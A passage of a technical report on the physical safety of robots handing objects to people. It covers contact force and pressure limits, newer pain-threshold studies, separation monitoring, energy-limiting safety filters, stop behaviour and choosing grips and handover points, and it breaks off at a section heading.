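These speeds are relative to the person. If the woman reaches for the mug at 0.5 metres per second, the robot can move towards her at only about 0.9 metres per second instead of 1.4. The model also assumes that tissue behaves like an ideal spring, that nothing absorbs energy, and that the motors stop pushing on contact. Tissue does absorb some energy, so the real force may be lower than predicted, but a motor that keeps driving the arm forward increases it.

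The estimate of m_R is another source of error, because an arm's effective mass depends on its pose and the direction of the impact. Doubling m_R to 11 kg lowers the limit for the hand only from 1.39 to 1.36 metres per second, because μ depends mostly on the hand's own small mass, but it lowers the limit for the chest from 0.81 to 0.60. The rule of halving the moving mass suits an arm bolted to a bench better than a walking humanoid. If a 30 kg robot walks into someone's chest with its arm held stiffly in front of it, most of its mass contributes to the impact, and the limit is about 0.43 metres per second, which is slower than most people walk.

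### Forks and cup rims

The speed formula also works with a pressure limit. The highest permitted force is then the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area, which for tableware is often far below the force limit listed in the table.

Suppose the robot presses the rim of a cup against the back of the woman's hand. If the rim is 2 mm wide and touches the skin along 2 cm, the contact area is 0.4 cm². The permitted clamping force of 140 newtons then produces a pressure of 350 N/cm², but the limit there is 190 to 200 N/cm². To stay within the lower figure, the robot would have to press with no more than 76 newtons.

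A fork is much worse because its four tines, with tips of about 1 mm² each, have a combined area of 0.04 cm². A blow of 280 newtons to the breastbone, which is within the force limit, would produce 7,000 N/cm², about 29 times the pressure limit. Keeping to the pressure limit would require a force below 10 newtons and, if the formula still holds for such a small contact, a speed of about 3 centimetres per second. Keeping to that limit still doesn't make the fork safe, because the Mainz experiment used a much blunter plunger and measured pain, not the force at which a point pierces skin.

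For factory robots, DGUV advises reducing force and speed first and, if the pressure is still too high, redesigning the tool with padding or larger surfaces. A home robot has to handle the cutlery already in the house, and it can change only how it holds a fork, not the fork's shape. A robot that relies on contact limits therefore also has to keep the tines pointing away from the person.

### Newer measurements

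ISO knew that many of the limits were weakly supported when it adopted them, and wrote in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change in later editions. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, explains that most of the limits were provisional because nobody had a complete, verified set at the time.

A Fraunhofer team led by the engineer Roland Behrens has since measured pain thresholds in 112 people at 28 points on the body. To imitate clamping, the experimenter turned a crank that pushed a plunger into the skin at one millimetre per second, and the volunteer pressed a switch as soon as it became slightly painful. To imitate a blow, the team swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the same points, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles in advance.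 The team used a rounded aluminium block 14 mm wide for narrow contacts and a foam disc 30 mm across for blunt ones. On doctors' advice, they left out the muscle at the side of the neck.

The tests produced about 29,000 observations and did not injure anyone, even slightly. The team then proposed new limits at the 75th percentile, the same percentile used for the Mainz pressure limits, for a workforce that is 70% male.

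| Body region | Clamping force now (N) | Clamping force proposed (N) | Force of a blow now (N) | Force of a blow proposed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 120–160 | 280 | 250–390 |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 | 80–100 | 320 | 140–180 |
| Chest | 140 | 60–80 | 280 | 110 |
| Face | 65 | 40 | No allowance | 70 |

The current force limits for the hand are well supported, but the proposed limit for a blow to the chest is less than half the current one. The proposed pressure limits for clamping are also much lower, at 50 N/cm² instead of 120 for the breastbone and 60 instead of 260 for the palm.

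Part of that gap may be due to an error in the older data. The Fraunhofer team repeated the Mainz method with 11 volunteers and got much lower pressures at most points. They also found a mismatch in the Mainz thresholds for the abdomen, which were 335 N/cm² for pressure but only 36 newtons for force. On soft tissue, that pressure over even one square centimetre of the plunger would correspond to about 335 newtons. Another team's results from 90 men were much closer to Fraunhofer's. These findings are a good reason to distrust the current pressure limits, especially for soft parts of the body.

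Putting the proposed 110 newtons into the speed formula would cut the limit for the chest from 0.8 to about 0.3 metres per second, but this is only a rough indication because the calculation still uses the old stiffness values. Fraunhofer IFF warns that tests which combine those values with the new limits would give incorrect results and could endanger workers. The institute has worked on new stiffness values from the same experiments.

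The limit also depends on the group it is set for, because women's pain thresholds were lower than men's at many points on the body. A limit for a group that is 70% male is therefore the wrong one for protecting the woman in the armchair. Putting an all-female group into the team's statistical model lowers the clamping limit for the breastbone from about 80 to 50 newtons, but three quarters of women would still feel pain at 50 newtons. For only one woman in ten to feel pain, the limit would have to be about 20 newtons, a seventh of the current 140. The 20-newton figure is uncertain because only 13 women took part in that group of tests, which makes the tail of the distribution hard to estimate.

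A separate ISO committee, which covers machinery in general, proposes similarly low limits. *Safety of machinery* (2025), its draft technical report, sets them for any part of the body up to the shoulders. For contact below the level of pain, it allows 44 newtons for a blow and 22 newtons for lasting pressure. These limits rise to 120 and 43 newtons if the same person is hit or pressed no more than once a day, though the heavier blow may cause a small bruise. The draft also limits sliding contact, such as rubbing, which the force and pressure table does not cover. ISO sent the draft back to the committee in February 2026, so the values may change.

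New numbers will probably take some time to reach the robot standards. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* says the standards committees have the Fraunhofer results and will take them into account in the next revision. The German standards institute DIN lists a successor to ISO/TS 15066 on biomechanical thresholds, *Collaborative Safety*, as a project that began in June 2025. Until it is finished, a home-robot maker that follows the published limits is using numbers that the best recent experiment suggests are too high for the chest, forearm and face.

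### Is pain the right criterion?

Some engineers think limits based on pain are too strict. According to an article in The Robot Report about the Fraunhofer tests, limits set at the onset of pain would make robots slow and less useful. Pain is also subjective, since mood and expectation affect when people report it. The alternative is to set limits at the onset of injury, usually the first bruise or swelling. The Fraunhofer team estimates from earlier volunteer studies that a blunt contact has to be about three times as strong to cause a bruise as to cause pain.

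By that estimate, a blow to the chest would start to cause bruises at around 330 newtons. The current limit of 280 newtons is closer to that than to the 110 newtons at which most of the volunteers felt pain. The dispute is partly about whether to tighten the rules to match their stated aim or to openly accept the pain that the force limits already permit.

DGUV accepts limits based on the onset of either pain or injury, depending on the collision risk found in the risk assessment. This seems sensible for a factory, where an occasional bruise may be acceptable if the machine spares workers heavy lifting. The argument for pain limits is that pain is the earliest measurable harm, and researchers can test for it in volunteers without hurting them badly. A limit at the onset of injury leaves no margin for a sensor error or an unusually sensitive person.

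The objection about speed is much weaker in a home, where there is little reason to accept a bruise for a faster handover. Over the last half metre, slowing from 0.8 to 0.3 metres per second adds about one second. Even at 0.13 metres per second, the speed the formula gives for a 44-newton blow to the chest, that distance takes about four seconds. A factory that repeats a movement thousands of times a day would lose a lot of production at these speeds, but the woman in the armchair would hardly notice the delay, and a slower arm is less likely to startle her.

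A more serious problem with pain limits is that they prevent injury only if pain comes first, as it did for the healthy adults in the experiments. People who have very thin skin or brittle bones, or who take blood thinners and bruise from a light knock, may be injured before they feel pain. A person with nerve damage may not feel a clamped finger in time to pull it away, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to tell anyone that it hurts.

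### Children, frail people and the face

The experiments did not test these people. The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and Fraunhofer accepted only people between 16 and 67 and excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. The draft from ISO's machinery committee also focuses on adults. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) argues that acceptable limits depend on the user and the context. For example, a robot near a premature baby's head or airway would need evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability. By the same reasoning, setting a limit for an 80-year-old's forearm would require evidence specific to people of that age.

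An engineer can't set limits for children by scaling down the adult formula. Suppose the effective mass of a small child's chest is 10 kg instead of the adult's 40 kg. With the adult force limit and stiffness, the permitted speed increases from 0.81 to 0.94 metres per second, because a lighter body moves away more easily. The arithmetic is correct, but it would be absurd for a safety rule to let a robot move faster near a child than near an adult. A child needs a lower force limit and a different stiffness, and both have to come from data on children. Until a manufacturer has such data, keeping the arm from moving near children is safer than guessing a percentage of the adult limit.

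DGUV sets a force limit for the face, but it relies mainly on designers laying out the workplace so that the robot can't touch the head, even if a worker misuses it in a foreseeable way. If they can't rule out such contact, they have to minimize it and measure it against the limits. The eyes and larynx must never be points of contact. A factory can keep the robot away from workers' heads fairly easily by restricting the arm to below shoulder height, because the workers are standing and their heads are in a predictable place.

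In a living room this is much harder. The woman is sitting down, so her face is at about the height where a standing person would hand over a cup, and it moves closer when she leans forward to take it. The robot could offer the mug lower and to one side, but a toddler's face may be at that height. No fixed zone protects both of them, so the robot has to detect where each head is and keep its distance. The protection therefore depends on how well the robot perceives them.

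### Heat, edges and liquids

Force and pressure limits also don't cover the top-ranked hazard in the armchair example. A nudge far below every limit in the table can tip a full mug of hot tea into the woman's lap and burn her. ISO excludes hot surfaces and sharp edges from its draft on machinery contacts, along with any harm that follows the first contact, such as a fall. Pagliarani and colleagues call for additional criteria for heat and sharp objects.

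For a liquid, the useful limit is on acceleration. When a mug slows down, the tea's surface tilts and rises at the front wall by r × a/g, where r is the mug's inner radius, a the deceleration and g the acceleration due to gravity. In a mug 8 cm wide with the tea 1 cm below the rim, the tea reaches the rim at a steady deceleration of about 2.5 m/s². An arm moving at 0.8 m/s would need at least 13 cm to stop that gently, and more in practice, because braking suddenly makes the tea slosh above its steady level. If the arm stops in 2 or 3 cm to avoid hitting the woman, it can keep the contact force within the limit and still throw hot tea at her.

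## Building the control layer that enforces the limits

Developers usually enforce limits like these in a separate program, called a safety filter, between the learned policy and the motors. The filter changes any command from the policy that would break a limit. Engineers can check the filter line by line, and as long as it doesn't depend on the policy, the company can retrain the policy without verifying the filter again. The filter can also run much faster, often 1,000 times a second, while a large policy may produce only a few commands a second.

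### How reliable the layer has to be

The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The level depends largely on how often the function may fail dangerously, meaning it doesn't work when needed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that ISO 10218 used to require PL d for nearly every safety function, while the 2025 edition gives each function its own default. A designer can choose a different level but must justify it with a more thorough risk assessment.

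| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Where the 2025 industrial standard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| PL b | 3 to 10 | Usual level for very weak robots |
| PL c | 1 to 3 | Emergency stop |
| PL d | 0.1 to 1 | Protective stop, reduced speed of at most 0.25 m/s |

These defaults don't bind home robot makers, but they are a useful benchmark. If 10,000 robots each run for three hours a day, the fleet accumulates about 11 million hours a year, so a protective stop at PL d would fail dangerously at most 11 times a year. Most of those failures would injure nobody because the robot wouldn't need to stop at that moment. No learned policy has shown anything close to this reliability. But a performance level doesn't show that the limit itself is right, so a PL d speed limiter could reliably enforce the wrong speed.

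### Speed and separation monitoring

While the robot is still crossing the room, the simplest protection is distance. For speed and separation monitoring, the program has to know how much room a stop requires. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses this version of the ISO formula:

S = (v_r + v_h) t_react + (v_r/2 + v_h) t_stop + C + Z_r + Z_d

Here v_r and v_h are the speeds of the robot and the person towards each other. During the reaction time, t_react, the robot has not yet begun to brake. During the stopping time, t_stop, its average speed is half its initial speed, but the person may keep approaching at full speed. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z_r and Z_d are the errors in locating the robot and the person.

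Suppose the robot's arm moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. If the system can't measure the person's speed, ISO assumes 1.6 m/s. The person and the arm then approach each other at 2.1 m/s during the reaction time, covering 0.21 metres, and at an average of 1.85 m/s during the stop, covering another 0.56 metres. The required distance is therefore about 0.77 metres before any margins. The person's movement accounts for 0.64 metres of that, so slowing the robot helps mainly by shortening the stop.

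The distance never shrinks to zero. Below half a metre the assumed hand speed rises to 2.0 m/s, so even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.2 metres to cover its reaction time. The robot could stop with its arm out and let the woman reach for the mug, which would avoid most collisions during the approach. But it still has to open its fingers and withdraw them while her hand is there, so the last part of the handover needs a method that permits contact.

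The margins can be large if the robot relies on cameras. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods...*, tested four kinds of neural network that locate people in depth-camera images, comparing the results with markers on one volunteer's body. Within four metres, the networks that located individual body parts misjudged depth by up to about 15 cm, which would raise the 0.77 metres to more than 0.9. At six metres, the error for some body parts exceeded half a metre.

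Delay was a bigger problem. The time between capturing an image and slowing the robot increased the required distance by up to nearly 1.4 metres, which corresponds to almost 0.9 seconds at 1.6 m/s. In the tea example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 21 cm. ISO 13849 also requires designers to use the worst-case delay, so they must judge a usually fast network by its slowest responses.

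Hidden hands are harder to allow for, because no fixed margin covers a hand that the camera missed. Bricher and Müller found that pose estimation, which locates the joints, struggled with partly hidden body parts and often misplaced arms. Outstretched arms were especially difficult when the volunteer sat far from the camera, and in some poses one network failed to detect a person at all. A woman in an armchair reaching out from under a blanket combines several of these difficulties. A second camera would help. So would a rule that treats any area the robot cannot see as containing a hand, although it would make the robot stop more often.

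### Power and force limiting near the person

Closer to the person, the robot has to move slowly enough that a collision stays within the contact limits. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a program that enforces this without knowing the policy's plans far in advance. In each control cycle, it adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of the next short movement, then calculates everywhere the arm and each part of the person's body could be before the arm stops.

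If the two regions don't overlap, the movement goes ahead. If they do, the robot's kinetic energy has to be below the limit for that body part. When a movement fails the check, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed, so it always has a verified way to stop.

The program also checks whether the body part could be trapped against furniture or between two parts of the arm, which matters greatly for sharp tools. For an edge striking a hand, Thumm and colleagues allow 0.375 joules if the hand can move away and only 0.02 joules if it can't. With the 5.5 kg effective mass used earlier, those energies correspond to speeds of about 0.37 and 0.09 m/s.

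Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks in the robot's workspace, then simulated how much of its planned movement the robot would have completed beside them. A fixed rule that stopped the robot whenever anyone came within 1.17 metres allowed 7%. Separation monitoring with continuously updated distances allowed 59%, and SARA shield allowed about 93%. In separate tests, the real arm struck a force sensor set up to imitate a trapped body part, and no measured peak force exceeded its limit.

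The guarantee depends on assumptions that are easier to meet in a laboratory than in a home. Cameras tracked the person's movements, and the program needs a map of everything a person could be trapped against, which becomes outdated when someone moves a chair. Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact, but someone receiving an object deliberately reaches towards the robot. The robot's permitted speed during a handover would therefore also have to account for the speed of the receiver's hand.

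Some robots instead stop only after they detect contact. This limits how long the robot keeps pressing but is too late to soften the initial impact. In the spring model from the previous section, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact with a free hand and 13 milliseconds after contact with a hand on an armrest. Thumm and colleagues' contact response took up to 100 milliseconds, so the robot has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

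### Impedance control

What happens after the first peak depends largely on how hard the motors keep pushing. An ordinary position controller increases the force until the arm reaches its target, even if a hand is in the way. Impedance control makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper connected it to the planned path:

F = Hẍ + Dẋ + Kx

Here x is how far the arm is from its planned position, and ẋ and ẍ are the speed and acceleration of that error. F is the outside force needed to push the arm off course. H is the inertia the arm appears to have, D is the damping, which resists motion, and K is the stiffness of the virtual spring. If the woman's hand blocks the arm and holds it still, the first two terms are zero and the force is Kx. With the arm 5 cm short of its target, she feels 15 newtons at a stiffness of 300 N/m and 100 newtons at 2,000 N/m.

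A soft arm is less accurate. If the controller doesn't account for a mug's 6-newton weight, the arm sags by 2 cm at a stiffness of 300 N/m but only 3 mm at 2,000 N/m. Low stiffness alone also doesn't cap the force. If the policy keeps moving the target forward while the arm is blocked, the gap between the target and the arm can grow from 5 cm to 30 cm. At 300 N/m, that raises the force from 15 newtons to 90. Designers therefore also limit the gap or the force itself.

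The virtual spring can also store energy. In *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024) tied a robot arm down with a string and raised its target by 25 cm, which stored about 6 joules at a spring stiffness of 200 N/m. When they released the string, the arm shot upwards. Something similar could happen if the robot's hand catches under the edge of a tray and slips free.

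### A safety filter that limits energy

A control barrier function is a way to write a limit so that a filter can enforce it continuously. The engineer defines a function h that is positive or zero whenever the robot is in a safe state. All the states with h ≥ 0 form the safe set. For a limit on kinetic energy, the function is:

h = E_max − E

where E is the arm's current kinetic energy and E_max is the most it may have near a person. Checking only whether h is still positive would be too late, because an arm at its limit may already be accelerating. The filter therefore also restricts how fast h may fall:

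dh/dt ≥ −γh

The arm can gain energy quickly when it is far from the limit, only slowly when it is near it, and not at all at the limit. The number γ determines how late the filter begins to intervene.

For each command u_policy, the filter finds the permitted command u that differs from it least:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg moves at 0.38 m/s, so its kinetic energy is about 0.4 joules. If the limit is 0.5 joules and γ is 10 per second, its energy may increase at a rate of at most 10 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1 watt. If the policy commands a push of 8 newtons in the direction of motion, that adds 8 × 0.38, or about 3 watts. The filter makes the smallest sufficient correction, which reduces the push to about 2.6 newtons. If the policy had commanded 2 newtons, the filter would have passed it unchanged.

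Califano and colleagues proved that the corrections in such an energy filter can only remove energy from the arm. They tested it on a seven-jointed Franka arm by suddenly moving its target 40 cm. The arm's energy reached 2.3 joules without the filter but stayed within the 1-joule limit with it. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it suits a neural network. *ContactRL* (2025) puts a similar filter beneath a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

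The filter worked less well when a person pushed the arm. The push briefly took the arm over its 0.3-joule limit, even when the filter used an estimate of the pushing force. Without that estimate, a steady push takes the arm over the limit by the power of the push divided by γ, so a 10-watt push with γ at 50 adds 0.2 joules. A higher γ reduces this excess but makes the filter brake later and more sharply, and at 50 the motors in the string test could not quite keep up.

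Somebody also has to choose E_max. Califano and colleagues suggest that a vision or planning system could set it according to how close people are. That would make sense in a home, where a limit strict enough for the woman's face would slow the robot unnecessarily when it is on the far side of the room. But the filter would then depend on the same distance estimates as separation monitoring. If the camera missed her hand, the system would set E_max too high and the filter would allow too much energy near her.

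Physical contact makes the mathematics harder. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai et al., 2025) explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when an arm goes from moving freely to hitting, sticking to or sliding along a surface. A single barrier function often stops being valid at these transitions. A handover goes through several of them in a second or two, so a proof that covers only the approach gives little assurance about the moments when the robot and the person both have their fingers on the mug.

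### Teaching the robot to vary its stiffness

An arm that is stiff while carrying tea across the room and soft near the woman would be both accurate and gentle. But raising the stiffness K while the arm is away from its target adds energy to the virtual spring, and the arm can start to oscillate. If K rises from 300 to 2,000 N/m when the arm is 5 cm from its target, that energy increases from 0.4 to 2.5 joules.

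In November 2025, Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method that prevents this during training as well as afterwards. It uses an existing mathematical result that the arm's motion is stable if two conditions hold at every moment for some positive number α:

D ≥ αH and dK/dt + α dD/dt ≤ 2αK

The first condition requires enough damping, and the second limits how fast the stiffness can grow. With the α of 0.05 used in the study and constant damping, stiffness can rise by at most about 10% a second. Kumar and Prakash write the stiffness and damping in a form that always satisfies both conditions, so the robot never tries an unstable combination. In most reinforcement learning, the robot would be free to try any stiffness and would be penalized for the bad ones.

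Researchers trained a policy in simulation with 50 rounds of 12 attempts each, then ran it on a Franka arm that handed a stationery organiser to a seated person. An obstacle blocked the direct path, and the arm learned to go around it. For comparison, they trained another policy with the stability conditions switched off for the second half of the movement. Its stiffness grew without limit, and the arm oscillated and became unsafe. Its score still kept improving during training, so a rising score is poor evidence that a policy is safe.

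On five other movements, the real arm's typical error along each axis ranged from about 2 mm to 3 cm. Kumar and Prakash also halved the permitted motor torques to imitate a weaker robot. The motors hit the lower limits in three of the five movements, but in none when the program scaled down the stiffness and damping to match.

The study is good evidence that a robot can learn to vary its stiffness without becoming unstable in free motion. But the stability result doesn't cover outside contact, so it no longer applies once the person's hand reaches the object. The training score also didn't account for the object's orientation, which hardly matters for a stationery organiser but would be a serious omission for a mug of tea.

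### Building the safety check into the planner

A filter can also make a learned policy worse at its task. When it changes a command, the robot ends up somewhere other than where the policy's command would have taken it, possibly in a situation absent from the training data. *SafeFlowMPC* (Oelerich, Ebmer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting the correction inside the planner. Its network uses flow matching, starting with a rough path and improving it in small steps until it resembles the demonstrated ones. After each of seven steps, an optimizer moves the path back within the limits on joint movement and collisions.

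Every path must also end with the robot at rest, so if the optimizer fails, the robot can follow its last safe path to the end and stop. The planner repeats the optimization ten times a second.

On 100 test movements through a narrow gap between obstacles, the results were:

| Planner | Reached the target without a collision | Deepest collision | Average planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFlowMPC | 86% | None | 62 ms |
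| SafeFlowMPC without the extra training on safe paths | 58% | None | 64 ms |
| SafeFlowMPC with full optimization | 87% | None | 93 ms, varying widely |
| Conventional planner without learning | 76% | None | 35 ms |
| Flow matching without safety checks | 22% | 8 cm | 33 ms |
| Simple imitation of the demonstrations | 2% | 8 cm | 1 ms |

Without the extra training, the optimizer still prevented collisions, but the robot reached its target much less often. Full optimization barely improved the success rate and often took longer than the 100 milliseconds available. When the target moved during the motion, SafeFlowMPC succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 15% for unchecked flow matching.

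For handovers, Oelerich and colleagues trained the planner on recordings of people passing objects to each other, including when the giver let go. On the test recordings, its paths stayed within 12 cm of the human giver's on average, compared with 21 cm for unchecked flow matching. They also show the robot handing objects to a real person walking past, but report no success rate or contact forces for these handovers.

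The paper says the method "guarantees safety at all times", but during the handover this guarantee doesn't cover a blow to the receiving hand or a person who leans into the robot's path. The planner treats the person's body as an obstacle but leaves out the arm, because the hand has to reach the object. It also uses only the person's current position and doesn't predict where they will move. If planning fails, the robot pulls its hand back, which is sensible before contact but could tug at someone who has already taken hold of the object.

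### When two limits conflict

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s when the woman's hand appears 3 cm in front of it. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², but the tea in the earlier example reaches the rim at 2.5 m/s². The filter's optimization problem then has no solution. The program may return an error or an arbitrary command unless an engineer has planned for this case.

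The usual remedy is to decide in advance which limit to relax. Here it should probably be the limit against touching her hand. If the arm brakes at 2.5 m/s², it reaches the hand at about 0.32 m/s, which is below the limits calculated earlier for a hand in open air or on an armrest. A light knock is better than spilling hot tea in her lap, although the knock could still tip the mug. If the obstacle is her face, both choices are bad, and the robot should already have been moving more slowly.

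Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter which acts only at the boundary may intervene abruptly or find no valid correction. This is one reason to design safety into the policy's own movements as well. A policy that already slows down near people would need few corrections from the filter.

### Stopping without making things worse

Stopping is nearly always the safe response in a factory, but whether it is safe during a handover depends on what the robot is holding, whose finger is in the way and how the robot stays upright. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting power at once, braking before cutting power, and braking with the power left on. The table applies these three options, and two that suit a handover better, to the armchair example.

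| Response | The mug | A trapped finger | A two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power at once | Drops if the gripper needs power to hold | Stays trapped if the gripper or arm locks | Falls |
| Brake, then cut power | Same, after a gentler stop | Same | Falls unless it has sat down first |
| Brake and hold position | Stays in the hand | Stays trapped | Can keep its balance |
| Brake, then soften the arm and loosen the grip | Stays if enough grip remains | Can probably come free | Can keep its balance |
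| Open the hand | Drops unless she has it | Comes free from the grip | Can keep its balance |

The 2025 industrial standard addresses part of this problem. IBF Solutions notes that the standard adds a "normal stop", which should not release the load unintentionally, and iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists trapping, loss of power and holding position as topics. But preventing a drop and freeing a finger can require opposite actions. A gripper that locks when the power fails protects the woman's lap, but it would have to spring open to protect her finger.

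Loosening the grip is often a reasonable compromise. If the friction coefficient between the mug and two robot fingers is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 6 newtons to hold a 6-newton mug. A grip of about 10 newtons leaves some margin and is weak enough for most people to pull a finger out. A wet mug needs a firmer grip, so the robot would have to measure slip instead of using a fixed force. The gripper also needs backup power to loosen its grip in a power cut.

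Two-legged robots have a more basic problem, which is that they can fall. If a 30 kg humanoid has its centre of mass 60 cm above the floor, a fall releases up to about 180 joules, over a hundred times the 1.6 joules the current limits allow for a blow to the chest. A filter on the arm's energy can't prevent a fall. The obvious solution is to stop the arms but keep the legs powered, so the robot can step back or sit down before anything shuts off.

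Modern humanoid software makes this harder, because a single network often controls the whole body. Cho and Paxton, in *From Capable Controllers to Deployable Humanoid Systems*, describe one such controller, HANDOFF, for the Unitree G1. It combines the skills of three specialist networks, for tracking movements, walking and recovering from falls. Such a robot may use its arms to balance, so freezing them could cause the fall that the stop was meant to prevent.

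If a stop is safe only when the robot stays upright, the balance controller is arguably part of the safety function. It would then have to meet a performance level, and a learned controller might need outside assessment under the EU's Machinery Regulation. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids this problem, and for bringing tea to an armchair, legs add little unless the home has stairs.

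## Choosing the grip, the meeting point and the approach

Before anyone touches the object, the robot has to choose where to grip it, which part to leave free, where to offer it and how fast to bring it. A safety filter can slow the robot's arm, but it can't correct a bad choice by turning a knife round or keeping a hot mug away from someone's lap. The right choices depend heavily on the object. A kitchen knife should arrive handle first, and a full mug has to stay upright with its handle free.

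A pill bottle is awkward to hand to someone with a weak grip because it has little room for both the robot's fingers and the person's hand. Choi, Chen and colleagues used a medicine bottle 8.2 cm long in *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, a study of people with motor impairments. If the robot's fingers cover 2 cm of it, the person has about 6 cm left, which is less than the width of most adults' hands.

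### Which part to leave free

*LLM-Handover* (2025) describes some early systems in which a person had to specify which part of each object the receiver would hold. That is impractical in a house with hundreds of objects. *Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers on Legged Manipulators* (Tulbure, Scheidemann and colleagues, 2026) presents AFT-Handover, a system that instead compares a new object with a few familiar ones. Its database can be as small as four objects: a mug, a hammer, a pan and a bottle. Each object has a map of where people's hands touch it, which other researchers recorded using heat-sensitive paint.

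Suppose someone asks for a knife to cut bread. The system then works in four steps:

1. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works out which part the person will hold and which part has to stay clear for the task.
2. The model picks the most similar object in the database and matches the parts, for example the knife's handle with the pan's.
3. The program lines up the two shapes, and a neural network copies the touch map from the pan onto the depth camera's view of the knife.
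4. The program scores the robot's possible grips and picks the one with the lowest score.

The score is:

s = 1.0h + 0.05d + 1.0f

Here h is the share of the person's part of the object that the robot would cover, d is the distance from the grip to the centre of that part relative to the object's size, and f is how awkward the grip is for the robot. The d term has a small weight, but as published it favours grips close to the person's fingers, which makes a trapped finger more likely.

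Because the formula adds the terms together, an easy reach can make up for a partly covered handle. That is reasonable for a spoon, but for a knife, keeping the blade away from the person should be a fixed rule that convenience can't outweigh. *Intent-Handover* (Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of this type. Its program discards every grip on the part the person needs, then chooses the remaining grip that best keeps the gripper away from where the person's hand is expected to be.

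Tulbure and colleagues checked by eye whether each grip would get in the way of the next task. AFT-Handover chose a suitable grip 83% of the time, compared with 79% for LLM-Handover using the same language model. A newer model raised AFT-Handover's score to 86%. The system scored 95% on simple tasks such as cutting with a knife, but only 34% on opening a jar with a spoon, because the model repeatedly predicted that the person would use the wrong end of the spoon. Even at 95%, one grip in 20 is unsuitable, so a robot that hands over knives needs a separate check on where the blade is pointing.

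In a user study, a fixed robot arm handed objects to 14 people from the university, who used each one straight away. Each person did seven tasks, once with each system. They had to change their grip before using the object in 8% of handovers with AFT-Handover and 19% with LLM-Handover, a statistically significant difference. For the mug, the figures were 0% and 21%. Ten of the 14 preferred AFT-Handover overall, but in such a small group that split could easily be due to chance (p = 0.088). They also preferred it for significantly more of the individual tasks.

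Fewer changes of grip probably make a handover safer, since you could spill a full mug or touch its hot side while shifting your fingers. But Tulbure and colleagues didn't measure spills or contact forces, and none of the seven tasks involved a knife. They also note that the robot's motion planner has no information about whether a mug is full, so the robot could spill the contents.

### Which way to turn it

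People hold the same object in different ways, which one average touch map can't capture. The same laboratory's follow-up, GENESIS-Handover, has an image generator draw several hands using the object, then converts the pictures into 3D hand positions (Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues, *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, October 2026). The robot looks at the receiver's hand, picks the closest match and turns the object to suit it.

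Twelve people received 60 objects with each system. With GENESIS-Handover, they could use the object without any adjustment 16 times, compared with 6 for AFT-Handover, and needed a large adjustment 11 times, compared with 21. The improvement was clearest for tools such as paintbrushes, but the mug was no easier to use. In a larger set of 85 handovers, the hand was visible to the camera at the start of only 37.

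One participant complained that the robot had offered the mug upside down. The handle was easy to reach, but any drink in the mug would have spilled. The system had no rule for keeping containers upright. Such a rule is simple to write, and a robot that carries drinks should apply it to every open container, even when that means overriding the learned model.

Current tests can miss this kind of mistake. *R2HandoverSim* (2026), a simulated benchmark, checks that the robot can reach the handover position, that its grip leaves the receiver's part free and that it doesn't touch the hand on the way. A robot could pass all three checks while handing over a mug upside down. The simulated hand also stays still, so the benchmark is a poor test of how the robot responds to someone who reaches out early.

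The robot should turn a knife handle first while still well away from the person, because rotating it nearby sweeps the blade through the space where a hand may appear. The ordinary force limits offer little protection if the blade hits a hand. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues are assembling a database of hand injuries from edged and pointed objects, using substitutes for human hands (*Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, 2024).

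### Where to offer it

Zhang and colleagues calculate a comfortable meeting point for someone sitting at a table. They start between the person's shoulders, move down halfway to the height of the tabletop, then go forward by

r = √(u² + f²)

where u is the length of the upper arm and f the length of the forearm. This is the distance from shoulder to wrist when the elbow is bent at a right angle. For an upper arm of 30 cm and a forearm of 24 cm, it comes to about 38 cm.

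When the woman sits in an armchair, a point 38 cm in front of her is directly above her thighs. This is a good place to hand her a pill bottle, but spilled tea would land in her lap. The robot could instead offer the mug above a side table beyond the armrest, although she would have to reach further. If she can't do that comfortably, handing her the mug may be the wrong choice.

Choi and colleagues used a simpler rule, with the robot holding the object 25 cm in front of the person's body and 25 cm below their face. They concluded that reliable handovers would need methods that cope with more varied postures and body shapes. *Affordance Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* reports an online survey of 259 people in which the preferred type of handover depended on how well they could move their arms. If the person has a weak grip, the robot might do best to lower the pill bottle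 into their open palm, so that they don't have to pinch it.

### Handing things to people who are moving

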